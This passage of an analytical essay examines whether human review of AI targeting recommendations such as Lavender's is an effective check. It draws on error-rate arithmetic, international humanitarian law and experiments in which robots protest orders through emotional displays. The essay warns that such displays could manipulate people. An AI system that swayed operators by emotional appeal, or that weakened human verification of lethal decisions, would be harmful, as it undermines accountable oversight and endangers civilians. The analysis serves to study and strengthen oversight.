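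Training is the main reason to expect operators to catch wrong recommendations more often than students do. West Point cadets followed an adviser's wrong answers much less often than civilians did, probably in part because they were better at recognising aircraft. But a trained analyst who sees only a name and a machine's recommendation has nothing to recognise, and so is hardly better placed than a student to catch a mistake. The officers said nobody required them to look further.

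The 20 seconds reportedly spent checking each name probably reflect a choice about how much checking was worth doing, rather than time pressure made unavoidable by the number of targets. At that rate, one officer working eight hours a day could check all 37,000 names in 26 days. At ten minutes per name, the work would take about 26 officers a month, and at an hour per name about 150. These are rough estimates, because analysts added names over time and serious verification can take much longer than an hour. But an army could find 150 analysts if it thought their work important enough.

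### Is approval a weak check?

Operators who approve most recommendations may still be checking them properly. If nine out of ten of a system's recommendations are right, an operator who checks perfectly will approve nine out of ten. How well an operator checks depends on how many of the wrong recommendations they catch.

Suppose that 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and that a reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones and approves all the right ones. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

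0.1(1 − c) / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − c)].

If a reviewer approves everything (c = 0), 10 per cent of the approved targets are wrong. Catching half of the errors reduces this to 5.3 per cent, and catching four-fifths reduces it to 2.2 per cent. If the reported error rate held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 would be mistakes, and a reviewer who caught half would still approve 1,850 of them.

Confirming that the target is a man catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. A man who shared a fighter's name or had a fighter's old phone would still pass. On the officers' account, c was therefore probably low, even if the reviewer made this check carefully.

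The 90 per cent figure came from the unit's own sample, and nobody outside has audited it. If analysts judged the sample with the same intelligence that Lavender had used, they would have missed any errors that came from it, and the true figure could be lower. A correct identification also does not establish who else is in the house. Abraham reports that the army usually attacked marked men at home, at night, with their families present.

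Deferring to a machine improves accuracy when the machine is right more often than the person, as the formula in the earlier discussion of Holbrook's experiments shows. In 20 seconds, a person may well do worse than a system that is right 90 per cent of the time. But the formula gives equal weight to wrongly rejecting a target, which leaves alive a fighter whom the army may find again, and wrongly approving one, which can kill a family. An operator who can't tell whether a recommendation is right therefore has a reason to withhold approval even if the machine is usually more accurate.

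In the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) offers a rival explanation that does not rely on the psychology of obedience to machines. He argues that the government wanted destruction on a scale that existing procedures could not sustain, and that AI supplied the targets. The army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or almost 430 a day. Ben Daniel also argues that when a human signs off in seconds, one can learn very little from the signature about who is being killed or why.

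If this is right, the check was weak because of the rules commanders set. An officer with no tendency to trust machines would have approved much the same names if he had followed them. The experiments then help explain why so few officers insisted on doing more than the rules required, but they don't explain why the rules required so little.

### What the law expects of the operator

Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but places no explicit limits on where they can use AI. The general rules on attacks still apply when they use it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that a target is not military.

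Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds all states. The duty falls on people, even when they use a machine's output to help verify a target.

How much checking the duty demands depends on what is "feasible". A commander under fire can do less checking than one working through a list of men asleep at home. If an army could have assigned more analysts or waited another day, it is hard to argue that 20 seconds of checking was all that was feasible. The IDF says its analysts did examine targets independently, so the dispute in this case is mainly about the facts.

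An operator who approves an unlawful strike might say that he was following orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, allows this defence for war crimes only if the person was legally obliged to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

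The defence of superior orders requires an order from a government or a superior, and a machine is neither. An AI targeting system such as Lavender holds no rank, nobody has a legal duty to obey it, and the names it displays are not commands. The operator therefore can't claim that Lavender ordered him to approve anything.

A commander's instruction to rely on the system, by contrast, is an order from a superior. Whether the operator could invoke it would depend on its content. An order to use a database is not manifestly unlawful, but an order to approve every man on a list without checking comes much closer, since the operator would have to ignore the duty to verify.

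The difference between obedience and deference also matters in court. An operator who doubted the recommendation but approved it because of an order would have to rely on Article 33 as a defense. One who sincerely believed the machine would rely on Article 32, under which a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. Trust in a machine could protect an operator better than obedience does, which gives operators an incentive not to check recommendations closely.

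The best-known US rule on autonomy, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every target. It also concerns weapon systems, and it is unclear whether software that only proposes targets counts as one. An army could therefore comply with the directive and still give its analysts 20 seconds per name.

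### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published by War on the Rocks, accepts that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but argues that they should redesign it rather than give it up. The experiments offer some guidance for that redesign, although none tested a remedy on working targeting staff.

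A general warning that a system can make mistakes seems to achieve little. Holbrook's robot gave people this warning beforehand, and most still gave way when it disagreed with them. The experiment had no group without the warning, so it may have helped a little. Specific information looks more useful, since West Point cadets listened more to an adviser they believed had been tested. An operator could likewise see how often recommendations of the same kind, such as those based mainly on phone records, have turned out wrong.

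Asking operators to decide before they see the machine's answer is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Holbrook's participants decided first and still abandoned many of their answers after seeing the robot's. No group saw the robot's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first made a difference. The method would still produce a record of how often operators change their minds, which a single approval button does not. It would also require commanders to give operators evidence they can assess without the machine. If a system has already chosen the names, operators would need to review a mix of people it did and did not select, because otherwise they would know its answer before they begin.

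A dissenting colleague could help operators refuse a targeting recommendation. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when two fellow teachers refused to continue or when a second experimenter of equal standing gave the opposite order. But in Burger's shorter procedure, a single actor's refusal had no effect, so one doubtful colleague may not be enough.

A military version could give a second officer, outside the first one's chain of command, the power to stop a strike. The second officer would have to judge the strike independently, because two officers who receive the same recommendation and the same 20 seconds to review it will mostly agree.

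In Götz's beetle experiment, nearly everyone obeyed a plain instruction, but most people refused when the experimenter also reminded them that the decision was theirs. Participants in the Polish and Manitoba experiments also knew that they could leave, but they had heard this mainly at the start, and many continued anyway. This suggests that a reminder works better at the moment of decision.

An on-screen reminder that analysts are free to refuse would have to be true. If rejecting targets counts against them at promotion, they will soon stop believing it. Letting them reject a target without first explaining the decision to the commander could also help, because dread of a confrontation is one of the better explanations of why people in the experiments kept going.

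In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz tested whether a robot could talk people out of an order they had given it. Students told a small Nao robot to knock down towers of aluminium cans. Their instructions were to have it topple at least one tower, and preferably more. Just before the task, the robot finished building the red tower in front of them and announced that it was very proud of it.

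The robot obeyed every command from half of the first 20 students. When the others told it to destroy the red tower, it protested. It first said that it had just built the tower, then that it had worked really hard on it. At the third command, it said "Please, no!", knelt and sobbed. At the fourth, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down.

All ten students destroyed the tower when the robot did not protest, and six of ten did when it protested. The published p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives 0.087, so the evidence for this first result is weaker than the published value implies.

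Later experiments make it more convincing. In one, 8 of 13 students spared the tower according to the results section, although the discussion implies 7. In another, a second robot protested on the builder's behalf, and 7 of 14 students spared the tower.

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues compared a humanoid with a modified cleaning robot. Four of 13 students spared the tower for the humanoid and 3 of 14 for the other robot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Altogether, including a further experiment with 42 students, about 45 of the 106 people (42 per cent) who met a protesting robot spared the tower. The weak point is the comparison group, which still has only ten students.

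The experiment by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz in *When Robots Object* is the most relevant to targeting systems, which communicate mainly through a screen. The robot protested either aloud or in writing on a laptop. Eight of 21 students spared the tower after spoken protests and 11 of 21 after written ones, but the difference was not significant. The paper concludes that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, even though more students spared the tower after written protests. In either case, an objection does not seem to need to be spoken to have an effect.

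Sparing a tower of cans is much easier than refusing a strike. The students could complete the task without the red tower, no superior was waiting for it to fall, and some of them spared it because they felt sorry for the robot. Briggs and Scheutz warn that displays of emotion could manipulate people into harmful choices. Any objection from a targeting system would therefore have to give reasons, for example that the target's phone changed hands last week or that a school shares a wall with the building.

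If a system detects a good reason against a target, it could leave that target out of its recommendations. An objection is most useful when it comes from a separate system that uses different data, because the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Operators may still treat the absence of an objection as approval, since Holbrook's participants became more confident even when the agreement was random.

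An army could test whether any of these remedies works by slipping false targets into the queue, much as airports test their X-ray screeners by adding images of fictitious weapons to the pictures of real bags. Analysts would receive invented names with plausible but flawed files among the real recommendations, and a supervisor would remove the invented names before they reached the strike team. If the analysts rejected all of 60 such names, they would probably miss fewer than 5 per cent of similar errors. If they approved most of them, the army would know before a real attack that its human check was not working.
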